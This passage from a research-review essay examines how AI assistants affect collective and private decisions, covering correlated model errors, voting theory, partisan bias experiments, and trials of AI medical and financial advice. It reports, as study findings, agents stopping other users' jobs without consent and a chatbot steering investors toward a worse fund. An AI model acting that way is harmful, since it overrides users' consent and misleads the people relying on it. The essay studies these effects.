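The fall from 98% to 80% is calculated on the assumption that voters were independent before the assistant arrived. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call this premise "notoriously violated". Voters hear the same speeches and read the same headlines, just as jurors see the same witnesses. If an innocent defendant looks like the murderer on the security footage, adding more jurors will not correct the verdict. Dietrich and Spiekermann replace Condorcet's premises with weaker ones. Voters may be wrong more often than right on some misleading problems, but their accuracy is more likely to be above 50% by any given margin than below it by the same margin. Larger groups are then still more reliable, but even enormous ones remain fallible.

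Even a small correlation between votes makes a large difference. *Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical paper on how groups of problem-solvers become reliable, shows that the vote share of n voters whose votes have correlation c varies as much as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones, and the 101 voters to about nine. A majority of nine independent voters who are each right 60% of the time is right only 73% of the time. By this rough measure, the shared assistant is better for the group once the correlation between voters exceeds about 0.05.

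The effect therefore depends heavily on what the assistant replaces. Suppose that 30 of the 101 voters used to follow a newspaper that was right 70% of the time, and the majority was right about 71% of the time. If the same 30 voters switch to the assistant, the majority is right 81% of the time.

What the assistant passes on also matters. According to Strnad, if one piece of information spreads easily and others do not, it can drown out everything else people knew, but discussion that gives everyone all the information lets each person make the best possible decision. An assistant that answers "weak lean: yes" is more like the first case. One that reports the probation, the changes of chancellor and the flooring company's donation is closer to the second, though it still chooses the same facts for everyone.

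### Whether different assistants err differently

Voters don't all use the same product. If five assistants were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, a majority of the five would be right 94% of the time. Voters spread across the five would collectively recover much of what they lost by giving up their own judgement.

Different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On a separate leaderboard of 349 models, where questions usually had more options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when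 they came from different companies. Although better models make fewer mistakes, users cannot count on other models to catch the ones that remain.

People would also pick the same wrong answers more often than chance, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Spiro reports that on 568 forecasting questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, while those of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Part of the 0.77 is unavoidable, because forecasters who both give an event a 50% chance will miss by the same amount whatever happens. The human figures also come from other research, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

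Li and Hai put 28 models through four tasks that involved approving or rejecting claims, solutions and programs, and collected 174,384 votes. Between openly available models from different families, the errors had an average correlation of about 0.6. Asking the same model repeatedly was nearly useless, since the errors were almost identical. For a very large committee of equally accurate models, their theory gives an error rate of

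Φ(−Φ⁻¹(r) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, r is the accuracy of one model and ρ is the correlation. If r is 0.8 and ρ is 0.6, the committee is still wrong 14% of the time. An unlimited supply of different assistants would thus raise the majority's accuracy only from 80% to 86%. The correlations varied widely from pair to pair, so a carefully chosen set of models could do better.

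Smaller tests have produced similar results. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models were each right about 82% of the time. A majority vote among them would have been right 91% of the time if their errors were independent, but it was right only 82.9% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, partly no doubt because weaker models outvoted it. On 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right, but a user would have had no way of knowing which one.

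The form of the question may matter too. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models on difficult science questions. It found almost no multiple-choice questions that every model got wrong, but it did find some when the models had to write their own answers to the same material. Voters mostly ask open questions, so multiple-choice tests may overstate how much a second assistant would help them.

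So far there is no clear sign that the models' shared errors have spread to human crowds. Spiro examined 179 Metaculus forecasting questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The crowd's forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict, but mostly because both were moving towards the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and it covered the first months of 2023. Metaculus users were also far more accurate than the models in the study, so they had less reason than most voters to defer to the models.

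Correlated errors can also cause harm through private decisions that affect outsiders. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with well under 1% if each firm had chosen at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so errors may not explain the whole gap. But when one model wrongly rejects an applicant, the next will probably reject them too.

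### Assistants that learn from their users

The calculations above treat an assistant's accuracy as fixed, but assistants learn from what people write, and people increasingly write what assistants have told them. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this loop. Each person starts with one noisy but unbiased observation of some fact, then repeatedly averages their belief with those of the people they listen to, until everyone agrees. The best consensus would give every original observation equal weight. The AI averages people's current beliefs, mixes the result with its own previous output, and feeds the mixture back to them.

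Suppose one community is twice as large as another, and people are five times as likely to have a connection within their own community as outside it. The larger community's observations should get 67% of the weight, but without AI they get 76%. Now suppose everyone gives an AI 30% of the weight when updating their beliefs, and the AI's output is half old and half new in each period. If its training data represent everyone equally, the model's formulas put the larger community's weight at 71%, closer to the correct 67%. If 90% of the training weight falls on the larger community, its weight rises to 84%.

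Developers would find it hard to choose the right training weights, because they don't know exactly how divided a society is or how much each group relies on AI. The paper's main theorem is that if the AI updates too quickly, practically no choice of weights improves learning across the whole range of possibilities. Giving extra weight to the smaller community helps only when the two communities are moderately separated. Specialised AIs, each trained on the people who know about one topic, improve learning on every topic, but replacing them with a single general AI makes learning worse on at least one.

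This model describes how opinions circulate. No new facts arrive after the start, and the AI has no information of its own. The model therefore leaves out a benefit of real assistants, which can read, for example, an accreditor's report that none of the voters has seen.

In the knowledge-collapse model by Acemoglu and colleagues, good personal advice removes people's reason to learn things that would also benefit others. They cite the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, where activity fell as people took their questions to AI. The same may happen in local politics. If the homeowner and their neighbours stop reading the local newspaper because an assistant summarises it, fewer reporters may be left to find out who is paying for the next campaign.

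In the model, more accurate personal advice helps people up to a point and then makes them worse off in the long run, while better sharing of what people have learned always helps. In its summary of the work, the MIT Stone Center proposes a temporary moratorium on AI agents, to let public knowledge recover, followed by a permanent cap on the accuracy of their advice. A critical appraisal, *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), calls this politically infeasible. It also objects that nobody has measured how readily people cut back their effort, that the model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge, and that people have often raised similar alarms before. An extension of the model partly answers the objection about AI-made knowledge by letting AI generate some general knowledge, in which case collapse leaves a reduced stock instead of none. The appraisal agrees that pooling human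 knowledge better would help, and doing so doesn't require deliberately making assistants worse.

### Simulated voters and real electorates

Assistants might also vote in people's place. In *Generative AI Voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) gave three language models survey-based descriptions of real voters and asked how each voter would vote. In two-option contests from US national elections, the models matched the voter's actual choice 82% of the time. In Aarau, a Swiss town where residents vote on how to spend part of the public budget, the match between individual ballots was only 27% in a trial survey and 5% in the actual vote, which offered many more projects.

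The AI ballots reproduced the group's results more closely than they reproduced individual ballots, especially under proportional rules. The usual "greedy" method funds the most popular project, then the next, until the money runs out. The method of equal shares, which Aarau used, gives each voter control of an equal part of the budget, so a minority can pool its shares to fund something it wants. Under equal shares and a similar rule, the results from AI and human ballots matched 69% of the time on average, about 31 percentage points more than under the greedy method. Some of that difference arose because equal shares funds more projects, but about 21 points of it remained when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners.

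The models tested, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B, are long out of date, and current ones might match individual ballots much better. The finding about voting rules may last longer, because it suggests that a town can limit the damage from inaccurate ballots by how it counts them. The study measured whether AI reproduced people's votes, not whether those votes served them well, so a model that perfectly imitated a misinformed voter would score 100%.

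These simulations cannot show how many voters would follow an assistant, or which ones. In the 101-voter example, the difference between 10 and 30 followers matters more than any plausible improvement in the assistant. Real users also get different answers because they describe themselves and ask leading questions. That could make their errors less similar across the electorate but more similar within each political camp. Campaigns will adapt to assistants, whereas nobody is trying to make an assistant choose the wrong answers in a benchmark.

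The theorem also applies only when a question has a correct answer, and many ballot questions don't clearly have one. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Which outcome voters preferred is a question about tastes, while which was better for the country is closer to a question of fact. The ballot question was what Britain "should" do, which can mean either. If voters disagreed about values, an assistant that brought them all round to the same view would have suppressed the disagreement without correcting any mistake.

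### Separate assistants for people who want different things

Groups can also do badly when nobody is wrong about the facts, because each assistant is working for a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served everybody with teams in which each user had a separate AI agent. The comparison covered 77 scenarios, with up to five models, in which users shared a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking.

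The coordinator did better than the team in all four settings. When researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, a team of agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 7% of the best possible value without messages and 30% when they could exchange them. A coordinator based on the same model achieved 64%. The gap was smaller in the queue for merging code, where the team achieved 81% and the coordinator 92%. In group orders and bookings, one user made a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured these requests about twice as often as the teams did.

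Selfishness explains little of this. In the computing task, agents often did nothing. As teams grew from 4 members to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. This looks like the behavior of voters who leave the reading to others, although the agents had no time or money of their own to save. Some GPT and Qwen agents did the opposite, repeatedly stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent. The group usually scored higher when this happened, because at least one agent had set priorities, but the users whose jobs were stopped might have objected.

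Communication often failed at the last step. In the group orders and bookings, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but in a third to a half of cases it had not yet read the request when it committed the group. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages corrected 73% of the orders that Opus 5 teams had previously got wrong, compared with 46% when the researchers simply reran them. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. This shows that much of the gap between the team and the coordinator came from poor procedure, which designers can fix. It doesn't show that separate agents are better, because the coordinator had not received the clearer instructions.

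The study compared two ways of using AI and had no groups that shared a budget or booked a trip without it, so it cannot show that assistants made anyone worse off than they would be without AI. Its users also had aims compatible enough to allow a sensible compromise. Neighbours fighting over new housing may not, and they would first have to agree whose coordinator to trust and how it should weigh a homeowner's view against a tenant's need for a home.

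## Experiments on whether stakes and feedback make people more accurate

The economic argument that assistants will help shoppers more than voters depends on two assumptions, that people think better when a mistake will hurt them and that they think better when they find out they made one. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mostly in experiments without AI.

### Paying partisans to be right

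In American surveys, people whose party holds the presidency report a healthier economy than their opponents do. Unemployment fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, under the Republican Ronald Reagan. When a national survey asked in 1988 how unemployment had changed, over 80% of strong Republicans but only about 30% of strong Democrats said it had improved. Survey respondents, much like voters, face no personal penalty for being wrong. If that is why they give wrong answers, even a small reward for accuracy should shrink the gap between the parties.

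Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tried this with two nationally representative samples during George W. Bush's presidency. Respondents estimated figures such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, with a time limit that made it hard to look them up. Some earned $1 or $2 for each correct answer. In the second survey, in 2008, another group earned nothing extra but read a message saying that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was really important. The researchers measured partisan bias by subtracting the percentage of answers that erred against the respondent's party from the percentage that erred in its favour. Across both surveys, money cut this bias from 11.5 points to 6.1, or by nearly half. The 2008 survey gave these results:

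| Answers in 2008 | No incentive | Message only | $2 per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in favour of own party | 38.3% | 34.9% | 34.1% |
| Correct | 33.2% | 33.5% | 35.7% |
| Errors against own party | 28.4% | 31.6% | 30.3% |
| Partisan bias, in points | 9.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

The free message worked as well as the money, which suggests that people needed a reason to treat the question as factual more than they needed a personal stake in the answer. The message made respondents less biased towards their party but left the share of correct answers almost unchanged, because they made fewer mistakes in their party's favour and more against it. These estimates are imprecise, and the 5.4-point reduction across the two surveys has a margin of error of about five points.

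Incentives made no difference to respondents who knew little about politics, perhaps because they wanted the reward but had nothing useful to recall. Incentives also seemed to work only about half as well when the question mentioned President Bush, although that difference could be due to chance. Many ballots print a party label beside each candidate's name, so voters usually see a similar partisan cue, which may make accuracy harder to motivate.

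Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, found larger effects. Small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by about 55% to 60%, and also paying people to admit they didn't know raised the reduction to about 80%. These percentages are higher partly because the researchers excluded questions on which the parties had not initially differed.

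Bryan Caplan's theory of rational irrationality predicts that people will give up comfortable beliefs when holding them has serious personal consequences. He welcomed the results in a blog post, *The Myth of the Rational Voter: Experimental Edition*, and was surprised by how large the effects were. But they don't fit his theory perfectly. Caplan's voter sincerely believes the comfortable falsehood. A dollar or two, offered moments before the question, leaves no time to learn anything new, so the respondents who changed their answers must already have known better or been able to work out the right one. Some of them seem more like Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky's expressive voter, who shows support for a side without necessarily believing its claims.

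### Cheering or believing

Suppose a survey in 2008 asks a Democrat for the unemployment rate, which is about 5%. The Democrat may know this and say 8% to make Bush look bad. Or they may have no figure in mind and reason that unemployment must be high because a Republican is president. Researchers call the first misreporting, or cheerleading, and the second congenial inference. Someone who misreports can still vote based on the truth, but someone who draws the congenial inference will probably draw it again in the voting booth, where nobody pays them to be accurate.

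Some people clearly misreport their beliefs. Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. Trump's was obviously smaller, but about 15% of Republicans chose it, compared with 4% of Democrats.

Most partisan disagreement seems more sincere than that. *Partisan Expressive Responding* (Graham, 2026) reanalysed 44 studies that had used payments, appeals for honesty and other methods to discourage partisan answers. On average, these methods reduced the difference between the parties by about a quarter, from 19% of the answer scale to 14%. Both explanations imply that the methods should work best on strong partisans and on educated people, but Graham found neither pattern. The cause of the remaining three-quarters is also uncertain, because people may stick to an answer despite an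 incentive without firmly believing it.

Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar let respondents search for information before they answered. Payment narrowed the factual gap only modestly and did not change partisans' preference for sources that favoured their side. Dolan (2020) reports in *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* that the gaps therefore seemed to reflect real beliefs. This matters for assistants because people consult them when searching for information, and here a modest stake did not make the search fairer. In *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, Dolan (2025) describes a later study by Graham, which suggests that partisan differences over the economy after the 2024 election may also have been sincere.

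Getting people to answer more sincerely doesn't necessarily make their answers more accurate. People often call an opinion a fact if they agree with it. Graham and Yair found in *Less Partisan but No More Competent* that people do this less if a survey first lets them say whether they agree, but are no better overall at telling facts from opinions. The free message in the 2008 survey also made answers less partisan without making them more accurate.

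### A month's income for the right answer

A dollar or two may be too little to make people think hard, so Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, offered some participants a bonus of 13,000 Kenyan shillings (about $130). That was more than the median participant's monthly income. Others could earn a hundredth of that amount. The 1,236 participants were students in Nairobi, and all of them had first worked on a different set of problems with no bonus.

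The problems had definite answers that most people miss. In one, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a scan detects 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. The student had to estimate the chance that a woman with a positive scan has cancer. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, but so do about 95 of the 990 healthy women. The answer is about 8 out of 103, or just under 8%. People usually guess far too high because they overlook how rare the disease is.

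Students apparently took the large bonus seriously, since they spent about 40% longer on the problems than they did for the small one. But their accuracy hardly improved. Of six types of task, the only one with a statistically significant gain was a set of trick questions in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Even with a month's income at stake, students got between 40% and 90% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. A group of 68 experimental economists and trained students had predicted that performance would improve by 25% from no bonus to the small one, and by another 25% from the small bonus to the large one.

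Wording made far more difference than money. In one task, students chose which of four cards to turn over to check whether a rule held. When the rule was about numbers and colours, 14% chose correctly, compared with 57% when they were enforcing the drinking age in a bar, although the logic was identical. An assistant can restate a confusing problem in familiar terms as easily for a voter as for a patient.

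High stakes may improve private decisions by leading people to seek help, even if they do little to improve reasoning. The experiment couldn't test this because the students worked alone. Most people who face a frightening diagnosis or a large purchase read about it, ask a relative or pay an expert. The problems were also free of politics, so the experiment didn't test whether a bonus can overcome party loyalty.

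### A bigger prize or a better adviser

*Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration* (Introzzi, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Milano-Bicocca, describes two experiments that varied the stakes and the accuracy of AI advice separately. Participants watched dots on a screen for half a second and judged which way they were drifting. They then saw a simulated AI adviser's answer and could revise their own. One adviser was about as accurate as the participant, and the other about 20 percentage points more accurate. Participants saw a summary of the adviser's accuracy before they started. A correct final answer earned either €1 or €20, and a wrong one lost half as much.

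In the first experiment, which had 44 participants, raising the stakes twentyfold increased the average time for the final answer from 3.6 to 4.3 seconds, but accuracy stayed at 50%. The quality of the adviser mattered much more. Accuracy was 45% with the equal adviser and 55% with the better one. The second experiment, with 55 participants, kept the stakes constant for long stretches instead of changing them from one judgement to the next. Accuracy was 54% at low stakes and 55% at high stakes, while it was 50% with the equal adviser and 59% with the better one.

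Introzzi paid participants the average result of their high-stakes judgements plus the average of their low-stakes ones, so getting one more €20 judgement right added only about 40 or 50 cents to a participant's pay. The thesis therefore can't show what people would do with €20 really at risk, although Enke and colleagues' results with much larger bonuses are consistent with its findings.

Participants also received the advice without having to ask for it. They used it about equally well whether the prize was large or small, moving about 40% of the way from their own answer towards the adviser's. If voters behave similarly, weak incentives may do more harm by discouraging them from consulting an assistant than by making them use a good answer poorly. However, voters might have a reason to resist advice about a ballot measure, while participants had no reason to resist advice about the dots.

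### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished two kinds of environments in which people learn from experience. Feedback is prompt, accurate and plentiful in a *kind* learning environment, but missing, late or misleading in a *wicked* one. His best-known example of a wicked environment involves a New York doctor in the early twentieth century who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor felt each patient's tongue without washing their hands in between, and so infected the patients. Each successful prediction made the doctor more confident in the method.

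People who buy a washing machine get accurate feedback on their choice, at least about faults that show up quickly. But for many private decisions, feedback is missing or misleading. For example, someone who takes a useless remedy for a cold will recover within a week anyway and may credit the remedy.

Voters get some feedback, because they can see whether prices or crime rise after an election. But they never see what the other candidate would have done, and much of what they see has causes outside the winner's control. A homeowner who voted for Measure A may notice in five years that the colleges are doing well but not know whether the tax helped.

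In a 2015 paper with Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer, Hogarth refined the distinction by asking whether people learn under the same conditions in which they later use what they learned. With AI assistants, the conditions can differ. Users learn how reliable an assistant is from recipes, directions and code, where they can check the results. If they then trust it equally on a ballot measure, they are applying a lesson from a kind environment in a wicked one. The trust may be justified, but they can't know that from experience with tasks they could check.

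Even good feedback doesn't always teach people when to trust a machine. *Algorithm Aversion* (Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, 2015) reports experiments in which participants did tasks such as predicting how well business students would perform. They could tie their bonus either to a statistical model's forecasts or to a human's, often their own. Participants who first saw how accurate the model's forecasts had been were less likely than the others to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human, because people lost confidence more quickly in a model than in a person who made the same mistake.

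Introzzi's participants did better. They were told the correct answer after every judgement, and they relied more on the better adviser even though it was often wrong. It may have helped that they could adjust their answers a little at a time instead of having to choose between the adviser and themselves. But even in these nearly perfect conditions for learning, their revisions differed from the ideal by about a third of the distance between their own answer and the advice. Voters get almost no feedback, so they are unlikely to learn from experience how far to trust an assistant.

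### Buying information for a group

Pëllumb Reshidi and colleagues tested rational ignorance more directly in *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition* (2021) by letting people buy information before they decided, sometimes alone and sometimes in a group. Groups that decided by majority were especially hasty and inaccurate. But when people had to settle in advance how much information to collect, they collected more than was optimal in theory.

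In *The Curse of Uninformed Voting* (2016), Jens Großer and Michael Seebauer studied groups of three or seven people who all wanted the same result. Each person could pay for a clue about which of two options was better. Participants bought clues more often when they had to vote than when they could abstain. Even when they could abstain, many voted without buying one, and their groups performed poorly as a result. Downs's theory explains why they didn't buy a clue, but not why they still cast a vote that could cancel out the vote of someone who had.

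Such groups are far smaller than real electorates. If the other six members of a group of seven vote at random, they split three to three 31% of the time, which leaves the seventh person to decide. A voter with a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election has much less reason to seek out information. But real voters pick up a good deal of information without effort from campaigns, newspapers and politically minded friends, which a laboratory lacks.

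Timothy Feddersen, Sean Gailmard and Alvaro Sandroni tested expressive voting in *Moral Bias in Large Elections* (2009) by varying the chance that a single vote would decide the result. Participants could vote for an option that served their own interest or for one that was ethically better. As that chance fell, participants voted less on self-interest and more on ethics, which is what the theory predicts. An earlier experiment by Jean-Robert Tyran, in which people voted on whether to give money to charity, found little support for the theory. Participants mostly voted for the donation when they expected others to.

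Even if Feddersen and his colleagues are right, their result isn't entirely bad for elections, because voters with little to lose can be generous as well as careless. The experiment also didn't test whether such voters make more factual errors, which an assistant could help correct.

### When politics enters private choices

Data from the COVID-19 pandemic suggest that party loyalty can influence people's beliefs and choices even when their own health is at stake. Jacob Wallace, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jason Schwartz (2023) matched 538,159 deaths in Florida and Ohio to voter registration records and calculated excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number that earlier years would predict. Registered Republicans and Democrats had similar excess death rates until all adults could get a vaccine, after which the rate was 43% higher among Republicans.

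The gap was larger in counties where fewer people were vaccinated, which suggests that vaccination explains part of it. But the researchers didn't know which of the dead had been vaccinated, and members of the two parties may have differed in other ways, such as their health or how much they avoided crowds.

The stakes were much higher than in an election. If a vaccine would save the life of one in every thousand older people who took it, an older person who took it would have 10,000 times the chance of saving their own life that a voter in the earlier example had of casting the deciding vote. But the feedback was poor, because most people who refused the vaccine survived and could reasonably tell their friends that they had been fine without it.

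Politics also affects people's financial decisions. In *Belief Disagreement and Portfolio Choice* (2022), Maarten Meeuwis and colleagues used the financial records of millions of American households to show that after Trump's victory in 2016, likely Republicans moved their savings towards shares and likely Democrats towards safer assets. Research by Alan Gerber and Gregory Huber, which Prior and colleagues discuss, also found that consumption rose after elections in areas with many supporters of the winner.

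These financial choices are weaker evidence of error than the deaths. Republicans and Democrats could reasonably disagree about what Trump's policies would do to share prices, but not about whether unemployment had already fallen. Prior and colleagues make the same distinction between predictions and reports of the past. The portfolios show that partisans believed their predictions enough to risk their savings, which makes those predictions hard to dismiss as cheerleading.

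### How much of the divide survives

Higher stakes make people try harder and sometimes answer more candidly, but people also need knowledge or skill to answer correctly. This evidence therefore does not fit a sharp divide between careful private decisions and careless collective ones. An assistant can supply some of the missing knowledge or skill to anyone who asks, whatever the decision. The most plausible remaining difference is that shoppers and patients have more reason to ask, and to ask again if the first answer seems doubtful.

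Differences in feedback and party loyalty don't always match the split between private and collective decisions. A retirement portfolio is private, but its owner gets poor feedback. Vaccination is also largely a private choice, yet for many Americans it became a sign of political identity. Measure A was a collective decision, but most Oakland voters probably had no strong feelings about it. An assistant might therefore help the homeowner more with the college tax than it would help a committed partisan decide about a vaccine, even though the partisan has far more to lose.

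Trials that compare a purchase with a presidential election can't separate the effects of stakes, feedback and loyalty, because all three change at once. A more informative trial would compare advice on a politically charged medical choice with advice on a ballot measure that neither party cares about.

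## Trials of AI advice on health, money and purchases

Trials of AI advice for patients, investors and shoppers have so far had mixed results. These people suffer the consequences of bad advice and often find out that it was bad, so AI assistants should clearly help them if stakes and feedback make advice useful. In some trials, the assistant could solve the problem but users failed to get the answer from it. In others, the assistant changed people's choices a great deal, for better or worse depending on its instructions.

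### Medical scenarios and real symptoms

Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at Oxford published a trial of chatbots as medical advisers in *Nature Medicine* in early 2026. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, more than 1,200 British participants, most without medical training, each received a detailed medical scenario. They had to work out what was wrong and what to do next, such as calling an ambulance or treating the problem at home. Some consulted a commercial chatbot, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o or one of Meta's Llama models. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly Google.

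Participants who used a chatbot identified the correct condition about 34% of the time, and chose the course of action that a panel of doctors considered right less than half the time. They did no better than the control group on either measure. But when the researchers typed the full scenarios directly into the chatbots, the chatbots named the right condition 94% of the time.

About half of the mistakes seemed to come from what users typed. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains lasting an hour but left out details of their location and frequency that pointed to gallstones, and the chatbot suggested indigestion. Two others had the same scenario, a bad headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised the one who described a terrible headache to rest in a dark room, but told the other, who added that it had come on suddenly, to get emergency care. Daily Sabah's *AI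 chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice* reports that some participants also misunderstood or ignored the chatbot's advice.

A patient without medical training doesn't know which details matter, just as a voter may not know that colleges have accreditors. Doctors ask questions to get those details, and Bean argued that chatbots should do the same. Missing details only partly explain the errors, because even with the full scenario, the chatbots struggled to tell emergencies from problems that could wait.

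The participants were not ill. People in pain can say where it hurts, and they have a strong reason to ask again if the advice seems wrong. In that respect the participants were more like voters than patients, so the trial may understate how much a chatbot helps someone who is sick. OpenAI has also retired the model used in the trial and says its current models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question.

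*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, has since tested how much those questions help. In it, 13,917 Fitbit app users described their own symptoms to one of five chatbots built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One chatbot let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked questions, such as when the symptom began and how bad it was, before suggesting up to five possible diagnoses. Some participants also reported a diagnosis from a clinician. The four chatbots that asked questions were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead, and their lists included the reported diagnosis in roughly 72% to 78% of cases.

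Their lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations, although the doctors could not ask questions. The study shows that a chatbot can draw out much of the information that the Oxford participants left out. But it scored the chatbot's diagnoses, not what users did next, and a person with five possible diagnoses still has to decide whether to go to hospital.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) came a little closer to users' decisions. Google offered the study to 5,960 American adults through its health app and compared a plain chatbot with two that guided people through preparing for a medical appointment. Users of the guided versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask, and independent clinicians rated their conversations as more comprehensive. However, participants answered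 the survey right after the conversation, so it can't show whether their appointments went better. Neither Google study compared a chatbot with ordinary web search, which GPT-4o did not outperform.

Newer products still make serious mistakes in some tests that don't involve users. Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI announced in January 2026, underestimated the severity of more than half of medical emergencies. The cause is disputed. An early version of *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributed such failures to the test format rather than the models, but the later title allows that both contribute.

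### Following advice about one's own life

People act on what chatbots tell them. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 British adults. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a problem with their health, career or relationships with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. A control group talked to the same model about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

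The advice did not make participants measurably happier. On a combined score from mood and well-being questionnaires, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower straight after the conversation than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Participants who followed the advice did improve more than those who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. People who act on suggestions may have been more ready to change something in their lives.

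Giving the model personal details about the user raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. It also led to somewhat better well-being at the follow-up, though still no better than in the hobby group.

This null result has two limits. Both groups talked to a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether AI advice is better than no conversation or than asking a friend. General well-being is also a blunt measure, because someone who takes good advice to see a dentist or update a CV may be no happier three weeks later.

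Participants in the trial also followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, more than 60% of the time. This casts doubt on the idea that people become choosier about advice when more depends on it. The researchers used AI to rate the stakes by how consequential, time-consuming and hard to reverse each recommendation was. Participants with the most severe problems were the least likely to follow the advice, but 62% of them still did. The researchers did not assign the stakes at random, so people with serious decisions may have differed in other ways, or received better advice. Participants may also have weighed the advice before following it. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons.

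### Choosing a fund

An investment experiment produced both the clearest improvement in people's decisions and an even larger deterioration. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had participants decide how much of a fixed income to invest in a virtual stock index over six periods. Participants then chose between two funds that tracked the index but charged different fees. One fund took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while the other took 6 units and 3%.

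The better choice depends on how much someone invests. With payments of 100 units, the first fund leaves 98 × 0.91, or about 89 units, before any growth in the index, while the second leaves 94 × 0.97, or about 91. With payments of 45, the first fund is better, leaving about 39 units against 38. The index moves both funds in the same proportion, so the cheaper one is the better choice regardless of luck or the investor's taste for risk, unlike in most financial decisions.

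Of the investors who received no advice, 64% chose the better fund. Other investors consulted a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had instructed to promote a randomly chosen fund. In some groups, the investor's "bank", played by another participant, supplied the chatbot. In other groups, a human participant gave the advice and earned a commission for selling the assigned fund.

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
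|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90% | 35% |
| Human participant | 80% | 49% |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of good choices by about 24 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and cut it by about 29 when it promoted the worse one. If it promotes each fund half the time, investors choose well about 61% of the time, slightly less often than with no advice. It improves choices overall only if it promotes the better fund more than about 55% of the time.

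An honest chatbot should pass that test easily. When the researchers simply asked the same model to identify the better fund, it was right 99% of the time. They did not test an honest version on investors, but the 87% suggests that one would help a good deal. Unlike the Oxford chatbots, this chatbot already knew the user's investment and both funds' fees, so it could give a correct answer even if the user described the problem badly.

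Investors did not become more cautious when they knew that the bank had an interest in their choice. The warning was weak because they did not know which fund paid the bank its bonus. In a smaller and less conclusive part of the study, advisers with professional experience narrowed the gap between human and AI influence but did not close it.

Little money was at stake, since choosing the right fund was worth only about 6 pence on average to someone investing the maximum. Real investors may be more careful when fees could cost them thousands. But they may not be much better at spotting a bad argument, since an incentive worth a month's income did little to improve Kenyan students' reasoning.

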